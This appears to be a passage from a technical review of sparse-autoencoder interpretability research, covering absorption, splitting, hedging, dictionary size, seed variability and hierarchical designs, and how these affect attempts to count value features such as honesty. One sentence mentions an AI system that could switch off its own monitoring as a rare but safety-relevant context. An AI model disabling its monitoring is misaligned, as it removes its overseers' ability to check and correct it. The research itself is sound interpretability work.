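Shi and colleagues object that the absorption rates depend on three hand-set thresholds, and that Chanin and colleagues did not estimate the procedure's false positive rate. They also object that the causal evidence concerns only one latent in one dictionary. The procedure does estimate ablation effects for every word it counts, but Chanin and colleagues ran the decisive control, removing the S direction first, only on the "short" latent.

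Chanin and colleagues defend their thresholds by saying that each lies in the middle of a range of values that give similar results. For the lead in ablation effect, they expect any value from 0.5 to 3.0 to work. The cosine threshold is a weak filter on its own, because a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations has a cosine above 0.025 with a given probe about one time in nine. Excluding false positives therefore depends mostly on the ablation requirement, and it is hard to know how well that requirement works without an estimate of how many remain.

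The procedure also misses some absorption. It requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to dominate, although several latents can absorb a feature together. It stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablation at the word has no effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, revised the measure to address these omissions. Their version does without ablation. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the rebuilt activation, which is possible at any layer. If the main latents together add *M* and the absorbing latents add *A*, the score for a word is

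$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

For example, the main latents might add 2 units of the S direction, and two other latents might add a total of 6. The score would then be 0.75. The original procedure would record no absorption because the main latents are still active. Words that do not meet the conditions for absorption get a score of zero, and the final score is the average over all test words.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the benchmark's rule with up to three absorbing latents per word, each of which must have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. A random direction in Gemma would almost never reach that threshold. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which are closer to the features that matter for values.

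The revision provides weaker causal evidence, because a latent can add the S direction to an activation without the model using it. The main result still held when Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with size in all seven designs they tested, though only slightly in one whose latents are organised into a hierarchy during training. They trained every dictionary on the same amount of text, so incomplete training of the largest ones could account for part of the increase.

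*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits *SAEBench* but does not examine its absorption score. Shi and colleagues report that another of the benchmark's scores ranked a dictionary made of true feature directions, with exactly the right strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries, which is a reason for caution.

### One binary attribute in ten or more latents

An earlier experiment found splitting with no visible meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Three attributes describe each sentence for this task: the repeated name, the other name, and a binary attribute for which of the two comes first.

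Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a reference dictionary, which gave good control over the model's answers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the same task without labels. Shi and colleagues note that the binary attribute was spread across at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no recognisable theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced this over-splitting in artificial data with two true features. Each data point belonged to one of two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, and its position within the cloud was random. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for penalty weights up to about 7, because the extra latents helped to reconstruct the random scatter within each cloud. When an honesty latent splits, the parts may therefore just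 be fitting noise, and need not correspond to different contexts, let alone different values.

The experiments also produced the opposite problem, which Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. When two attributes mattered for the task and one had a slightly larger magnitude, the autoencoder tended to learn only the larger one. An autoencoder could similarly miss a value with a weak signal if a topic with a stronger signal usually accompanied it.

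### Small dictionaries merge features

Large dictionaries can split features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries have a different fault, which they call hedging. When a feature has no latent, the autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of that feature into the latent for a correlated one.

The simplest case has a parent feature, a child feature and one latent. The parent is present in 25% of inputs, and the child accompanies it in a fifth of those. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent's direction towards the child makes the reconstruction worse when the parent is alone but better when both are present. For a latent of length one, the best tilt gives the child 0.24 times the weight of the parent and lowers the error to about 0.038. The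 trained autoencoder learned a ratio of about a quarter.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy, when two features are correlated. If the correlation is positive, the latent for one feature can take on part of the other, although a strong enough L1 penalty sometimes prevents this. If the correlation is negative, the latent takes on a negative component of the other feature, and a stronger penalty does not help.

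To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. For comparison, they also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. One new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these and other links.

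When the measurement was repeated on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents and below, but it never fell to zero. Dictionaries of about 65,000 latents also show substantial absorption, so no size tested eliminated both problems.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | larger | smaller |
| Part of the loss responsible | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
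| Features affected | parent and child | any correlated features |
| Effect on an honesty latent | silent in some honest texts | includes features that accompany honesty |
| Risk when counting values | one value looks like several | several values look like one |

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still merge features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with five features, of which two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise independent. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved the autoencoder away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each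 mixed in part of the fifth feature.

This makes it harder to tell one shared value from several separate ones by comparing decoder directions. The four features were at right angles, so correct latents for them would have cosines of 0 with one another. If each latent also contains the fifth feature at half strength, the cosines rise to 0.2. They also rise if the fifth feature is negatively correlated with the others, because the latents then share a negative component. An intermediate cosine in a real dictionary could therefore reflect either partial sharing or a sparsity setting that is too strict.

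Reconstruction error does not reveal that latents have mixed features together, because mixtures can reconstruct the data better than the true features do. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average, but the autoencoder could use only five latents. Every latent in the trained dictionary was a mixture, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions under the same limit. Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

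No one can count the features present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign that a dictionary has the right number of active latents. In the artificial data, the average overlap between decoder directions was smallest when the number of active latents matched the number of active features. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and performance on more than 100 probing tasks peaked at about the same point. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents, even for large models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public dictionaries are too sparse.

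Their evidence is stronger against very low settings than for any particular setting, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. *SAEBench*, which weighs several goals against one another, recommends 50 to 150. The GPT-4o dictionary with the three sarcasm latents allows 64, but results from much smaller models cannot establish whether that is too few for GPT-4o. A low setting makes values harder to study because it increases both absorption and mixing.

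### From spelling to values

Absorption can also affect features other than letters, and it can happen without a strict hierarchy. In another artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent latent's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present. A weak correlation may be harmless. In one test by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, the second feature accompanied the first only 40% of the time, and an autoencoder with a latent for each feature recovered both.

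Value-related features probably cover this whole range. "Admitting a mistake" nearly always involves honesty, much as the word "short" always starts with S, so it is a likely candidate for absorption. Medical advice is only loosely related to honesty, so a dictionary without spare latents might represent the two separately.

The absorption rates come from one task, so a rate of 0.35 for first letters gives no estimate for honesty. An inactive latent is also harder to interpret in the case of honesty. With "short", spelling determines the correct label, and the model's answer confirms that it has the letter. If an honesty latent is inactive on a truthful medical answer, a child latent may have absorbed honesty, or the model may have produced the answer from medical knowledge without representing honesty at all. The control used on "short" could help distinguish these cases. Researchers would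 look for the honesty direction inside the active latents, remove it, and see whether the model's answers become less honest.

Merged latents raise a similar difficulty. In artificial data, a latent that combines two features is wrong because the researchers created the features separately. But Shi and colleagues point out that a model can itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that also merges them describes the model correctly. If a small dictionary has one latent for both honesty and kindness, the cause may be hedging, or the model may represent the two as one.

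## One model read with dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers have no answer key for values as they do for spelling, but they can compare several dictionaries trained on the same model, where any difference comes from the dictionaries. Researchers first noticed feature splitting this way. In 2023, a team at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

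Part of this split reflects a real difference between letters and digits. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits in the same token, so the token after a group of digits never starts with another digit. The latents for letters and digits raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the latent for digits gives less weight to further digits. The model seems to treat the two cases mostly alike, with one useful difference, so neither a count of one feature nor a count of two fully describes what it does.

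### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

Templeton and colleagues saw splitting on a much larger scale. Their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million latents, had one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million-latent dictionary had two, and the 34-million-latent dictionary had eleven, all more specific than the original and close to it in direction.

Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing similar in that neighbourhood. Even the largest was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. If a latent for honesty in fiction appeared only in the largest dictionary, it could therefore be either a piece of a general honesty latent or a concept the smaller dictionaries had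 missed.

The boundaries between latents can also be unclear, especially for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked at the latents around one for inner conflict and found regions for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles, and guilt and reluctance, but no clean clusters. Anyone counting the concepts there would have to decide where one ends and the next begins.

### How common a concept must be

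Templeton and colleagues also estimated how common a concept must be to get its own latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

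They did not test values, but the rule gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose honesty comes up in medical contexts once every 500,000 tokens, in legal contexts once every 2 million, in veterinary contexts once every 8 million, and in beekeeping once every 100 million.

| Dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent | Contexts likely to have their own honesty latent |
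|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens | medicine |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens | medicine, law |
| 34 million | 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens | medicine, law, veterinary care |

The last column is inferred from invented frequencies. In this example, the number of honesty latents rises from one to three because people write about some contexts more than others. The table would be the same whether the model had one value for all four contexts or a separate value for each. A dictionary may therefore exaggerate divisions in common contexts and miss them in rare ones. The rare contexts may matter most for safety. For example, ordinary text seldom describes an AI system that could switch off its own monitoring.

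The inference is uncertain because the tested concepts all had one-word names, whereas honesty in medicine combines two concepts. A concept can also be present in the reconstruction without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state.

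### Stitching two dictionaries together

To separate splitting from the discovery of new concepts, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, and each of the others had twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, the procedure is:

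1. Compare the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with every decoder direction in the smaller one, and keep the highest cosine.
2. If the highest cosine is below 0.7, classify the latent as novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. Otherwise, classify it as a reconstruction latent and link it to every latent in the smaller dictionary with which it has a cosine above 0.7.
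4. For each group of linked latents, remove the members that came from the smaller dictionary and insert those from the larger one.

The first two steps add information, and the last two replace information that the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues used the procedure to move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

Compared with the 768-latent dictionary, the 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 novel latents (43%) and 879 reconstruction latents (57%). Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller dictionary's latents were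 therefore an incomplete list of what the model represents.

Adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart usually increases the error, because the dictionary then counts the same content twice. But the division between novel and reconstruction latents is not sharp. When Leask and colleagues added the latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the method imposes a cutoff on a continuous range of cosines. The best cutoff also varies between models, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

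The honesty example shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose the smaller dictionary has separate latents for honesty and medicine, at right angles. A medical-honesty latent that combines them equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent linked to both. If the medical part is twice as strong, the cosines are 0.89 with medicine and 0.45 with honesty, so the latent would count as a version of the medical latent with no link to honesty. A latent that combines three such concepts equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though the smaller dictionary already has a latent for each concept. With the Gemma cutoff of 0.4, all three combined latents would count as reconstruction latents linked to every concept they combine.

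Swapping groups of linked latents almost always reduced the number of active latents, as the theory of splitting predicts. Some latents in the larger dictionary were also similar to several in the smaller one, having formed by combination like the "red triangle" latent. A specific latent in a larger dictionary therefore does not always correspond to a single, more general latent in a smaller one.

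### Latents made of other latents

If large dictionaries combine simpler concepts, another autoencoder might be able to separate them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another dictionary instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used an average of about four to rebuild each direction.

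The latent for Albert Einstein had meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with E. The latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

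Meta-latents resemble the latents of small dictionaries trained directly on the model. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary small dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary are thus partly combinations of latents in smaller ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may be specific to each latent, or it may come from further components that the meta-SAE did not find.

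In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an informal account of the same project, Bart, Michael and Patrick studied splitting with a second meta-SAE, trained on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. A latent for the word "talk" in the 24,576-latent dictionary had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, the latent split into seven. The six they describe all had the same meta-latent, and most also had others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for phrases like "let's".

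The same pattern among honesty latents would suggest a shared component with additions for each context, but this evidence would be weaker than it appears. General latents such as "talk" occur in several of the eight dictionaries, so they appear more often in the meta-SAE's training data, which makes it more likely to learn a meta-latent for them. Meta-latents cannot settle the number of values either, because someone has to choose the size of the meta-SAE too. Bart and colleagues note that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again.

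Shi and colleagues object that rebuilding decoder directions with a meta-SAE does not show that the model uses the components. A small experiment by Bart and colleagues partly answers this. When they turned off GPT-2's latent for Tokyo and turned on the one for Paris, the model favoured France, French, Europe and the euro as Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. By editing meta-latents inside the Tokyo latent, they could change the language and currency while leaving the city in Japan and Asia, so parts of one latent had partly separate effects. But they tested only a few cities and searched through all combinations of meta-latents to find edits that worked. One of these edits moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for "-us" in words, and they had no satisfying explanation for why it worked.

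### General latents that return

Recent evidence suggests that many latents persist as dictionaries grow, rather than splitting until no general latents remain. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained.

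They also examined three hierarchies: word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, from most general to most specific, the best match was in one of the two largest dictionaries. In some cases a general latent became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then returned at larger ones. In those cases, someone who compared only a small and a medium dictionary would have concluded that the general concept had split permanently.

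Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They illustrate it with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. With a very small vocabulary, the person might invent one word for the pair. But describing a tree alone would then require that word plus another for "without the pavement", so separate words for the tree and the pavement become more useful as the vocabulary grows.

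This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a general latent and a strictly nested specific one, because the two theories assume different objectives. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, so replacing two active latents with one always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and measure only reconstruction error. As long as the limit is high enough for all the features present, using fewer latents brings no benefit, so a general latent can be active alongside a specific one.

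An experiment with latents for letters supports this explanation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares TopK dictionaries that each have about 65,000 latents but differ in how many are active per token. When a child latent was active, the parent latent was also active in 41% of cases with 40 active latents per token, and in 91% with 160. A researcher could therefore see either a general latent with exceptions or a nearly complete hierarchy without changing the dictionary size.

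Peng and colleagues' results may not carry over to values in chat models. An embedding model summarises a text and does not act on preferences, and places and species form clearer hierarchies than values do. Their theory also assumes that basic features exist. Many latents persist across dictionary sizes, which is evidence for that assumption, but about 30% of the latents in the 4,000-latent dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and a latent for a value could be among them.

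Some of the splitting may also be specific to methods that reconstruct activations or layer outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, with a method that divides a model's weights into components. It counts a component as split if at least two components in another version have output directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to its own. Splitting was common in transcoders, but only 2.7% of the weight-based method's components split in a version eight times as large. However, cosine similarities between components from different versions of the weight-based method were generally low, so the figure may be low partly because few components matched anything.

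### A finding that changes with dictionary size

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows how dictionary size can affect a conclusion about a model. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Chopra fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and asked which of the model's features had changed and whether those features were related to the task.

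To find out, Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original model's activations along the most disruptive of them, and recorded which latents switched on or off most often. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted these latents into seven categories based on short descriptions. One category, "collateral", was for latents with no apparent connection to the model's work as an assistant, such as those for trivia or particular people and places. Chopra repeated the analysis with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. The shares of collateral latents at layer 22, near the end of the model, were:

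| Fine-tuning task | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Mathematical word problems | 11 of 30 (37%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Logical inference | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

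For tool calling, more than two fifths of the affected features seemed unrelated to the model's work as an assistant with the smallest dictionary, compared with about one eighth with the largest. The fine-tuned model was the same in both cases. Chopra suggests that small dictionaries combine unrelated concepts in one latent, which makes it look irrelevant. The main results use the largest dictionary.

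This explanation fits the evidence on hedging, but the numbers are small and the pattern does not hold everywhere. At layer 7, the collateral share for mathematics rose from 30% in the smallest dictionary to 50% in the other two, while the share for tool calling fell from 70% to 30% and then rose to 40% as the dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary does not reliably lower the share, so neither the smallest nor the largest gives a safe upper or lower limit on it.

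The other six categories include persona and safety. When the collateral share falls, their combined share must rise, so a study of how much fine-tuning affects a model's persona could also reach different answers depending on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues, who regard dictionary size as a subjective choice, found similar variation when they used single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, with the relation between size and accuracy depending on the dataset.

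### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Researchers need to know how much dictionaries of the same size differ before they attribute a difference to dictionary size. Training starts from random numbers, and changing the seed that produces them can change which latents the autoencoder learns.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 6% of the latents had no match with a cosine above 0.7. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 latents with one of 768, 43% had no match. Chance differences between training runs therefore explain little of the effect of size in these dictionaries.

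Agreement was much lower for a larger dictionary trained on a larger model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with an L1 penalty at the same level of sparsity. The two studies used different models and trained on different parts of them, so dictionary size may be only one reason for the gap between 94% and 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

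The training text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different collections of text and found that any two had between 26% and 59% of their latents in common. For principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%. So sparse dictionaries find some of the same structure in different texts, but a value that is common in one collection and rare in another might have a latent in only one of the dictionaries.

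The latents that change from run to run may matter less than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

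Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents still lay in subspaces, or sets of directions, that different runs recovered consistently. Suppose a model represents honesty in a plane, with one axis for not lying and another for volunteering information. One run might learn two latents along these axes, and another might learn three latents with different labels at other angles in the same plane. If the pieces of a split value are unstable in this way, comparing the subspace they span across runs is more reliable than comparing the individual latents.

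### Do the pieces of a split latent have different effects?

Stitching, meta-SAEs and comparisons between seeds mostly examine how latents are arranged. Whether a split reflects separate features also depends on how the model uses the latents. If changing one honesty latent affected only medical answers and changing another affected only legal ones, that would be evidence that the two represent separate values.

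Shi and colleagues discuss this test for the name-order attribute in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues found spread over at least ten latents. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents have distinct causal roles. More recent experiments on other models do not test split latents this way either.

Ablating a single latent can have little effect when others represent the same thing. *Many Are My Names* reports that in a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The study therefore used steering, which can reveal a latent's influence even when others share its role.

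Steering has the opposite problem as a test of whether latents have separate roles. In the earlier honesty example, each context-specific latent's direction includes the general honesty direction $v$, so adding the medical-honesty direction could make legal answers more honest too. That result would show that the latent can influence honesty, but not whether the model normally uses it outside medicine.

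Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their steering experiment with word families. Reversing a family's shared direction reversed its effect, and random directions did not produce the same result. This links the effect to the family's directions as a group, but not to any one latent.

A latent with a single role may also have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can contribute consistently to the model's behaviour without always making the same words more likely. An honesty latent might make "I don't know" more likely in one conversation and "yes, I made that mistake" more likely in another. Researchers who compared only the words would count two roles instead of one.

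To test the three sarcasm latents in GPT-4o convincingly, researchers would therefore have to separate the direction the latents share from the part specific to each. They could remove the shared direction from all three and measure whether sarcasm disappears in advice, reported speech and fiction. They could then restore it, remove each specific part in turn, and check whether sarcasm changes only in the matching context.

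## Dictionaries built to keep general and specific features

A small dictionary may have a latent for honesty but none for honesty in medicine, and a large one may have the reverse. If one dictionary could contain both latents and show which is the parent, researchers would not have to pick a size before asking whether a value is unified. Several groups have redesigned the sparse autoencoder with this aim.

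### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains them all. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it. Bussmann and colleagues add up the errors:

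$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ helps revive dead latents. The version for language models keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens instead of using a sparsity penalty. This fixes the average number of active latents per token.

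The earlier honesty example shows why this protects general latents. Suppose the inner dictionary has the four latents for honesty and the three contexts, and the outer dictionary adds one for medical honesty. In an ordinary autoencoder, the new latent would replace the latents for honesty and medicine on honest medical texts. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the inner dictionary would then have no active latents on those texts, and its squared error would rise from 0 to 2. The sparsity penalty, with a weight of 0.1 as before, would fall by only 0.059, so the general latents stay active.

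This protection does not prevent splitting within the inner dictionary. With six latents instead of four, the inner dictionary could split honesty by context, as an ordinary dictionary does. A general latent is therefore protected only if the inner dictionary is too small to split it.

### Fewer gaps, slightly worse reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka design on artificial data with a tree of features, in which each child occurred only with its parent. In an ordinary autoencoder, parent latents turned off when their children were active. The Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features with little overlap, and its parent latents stayed active. However, they trained it to match the true average number of active features, about 1.23, which is unknown for language models.

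In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general one that still responded to both names.

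The largest test used Gemma 2 2B and a Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 inside it. At 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same size. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. But the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

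Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than other designs on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the board supplies the correct features. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared Matryoshka dictionaries with a simpler method that ranks an ordinary dictionary's latents by average squared activation and keeps only the top ones. The Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations better at every size, but the pruned dictionaries' latents were easier to interpret.

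### The settings still matter

Researchers who use this design must choose how many nested dictionaries to train, how large to make them and how much weight to give each one's error. Bussmann and colleagues found that giving less weight to the inner dictionaries improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Training three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Training ten instead of five slightly reduced absorption, but the latents were harder to interpret and the model's predictions were worse when it used the rebuilt activations.

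Small inner dictionaries also reintroduce hedging, in which a latent mixes in features that often occur alongside its own. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* warns that hedging may distort latents that avoid absorption. The innermost dictionary in the Gemma test had 2,048 latents, and ordinary dictionaries of that size hedge heavily, so a general honesty latent there might also partly represent kindness or formality.

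Public collections still include dictionaries of different sizes. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used Matryoshka training to build dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models and released them in sizes from about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

### The geometry of categories

Matryoshka training does not record which specific latents belong to which general ones, but other designs build these links in. One relies on a finding in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), a study of the vectors that Google's Gemma uses to assign probabilities to output tokens.

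They define a concept by the tokens that have it, so "animal" includes "dog" and "owl". Moving an activation along the animal direction should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. Otherwise, the direction would mix the general concept with a more specific one. From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that a parent's vector is at right angles to whatever distinguishes a child from it:

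$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector specific to mammals. The differences between mammals, birds and fish lie in a subspace perpendicular to the "animal" vector, where the categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, and these roughly fitted this picture. If values had the same structure, the vector for honesty in medicine would be a general honesty vector plus a perpendicular vector specific to medicine.

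*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same patterns appear in categories of unrelated things, and even when random vectors replace the model's trained ones. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes vectors towards right angles. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular even without this rescaling.

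Park and colleagues replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. They had added a control that shuffled the vectors among the tokens. Parent and child vectors were still perpendicular after shuffling, because the words used to estimate a child's vector were also among those used for its parent. When they estimated the two from separate words, the right angles disappeared in the shuffled data but remained in the real data. This answers the objection about right angles well, but it does not show that the simplices are meaningful.

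Even a real hierarchy in the vectors may have no special role in the model. Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, this tendency is enough for the main directions of variation to separate broad categories first, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. A general honesty direction could likewise reflect how people write about honesty, whether or not the model uses it to choose its answers.

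The evidence also comes from single words, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that it is unclear how to define concepts such as truthfulness or sycophancy in this framework.

### A small dictionary under each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, turned this geometry into a design with two levels. A top-level dictionary contains the general latents, and each of them has its own small dictionary of children. The reconstruction is

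$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j\,d_j + P_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j(P_j^{\text{down}}\,x) \right)$$

For each of the $k$ strongest top-level latents, the first term adds the parent's decoder direction $d_j$ with strength $z_j$. The second term adds a refinement. The matrix $P_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small autoencoder activates just one of its 16 or 64 latents, and $P_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The two terms thus represent a corgi as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss includes a tenth of the error that the top level makes alone, which discourages parents that do nothing but activate their children.

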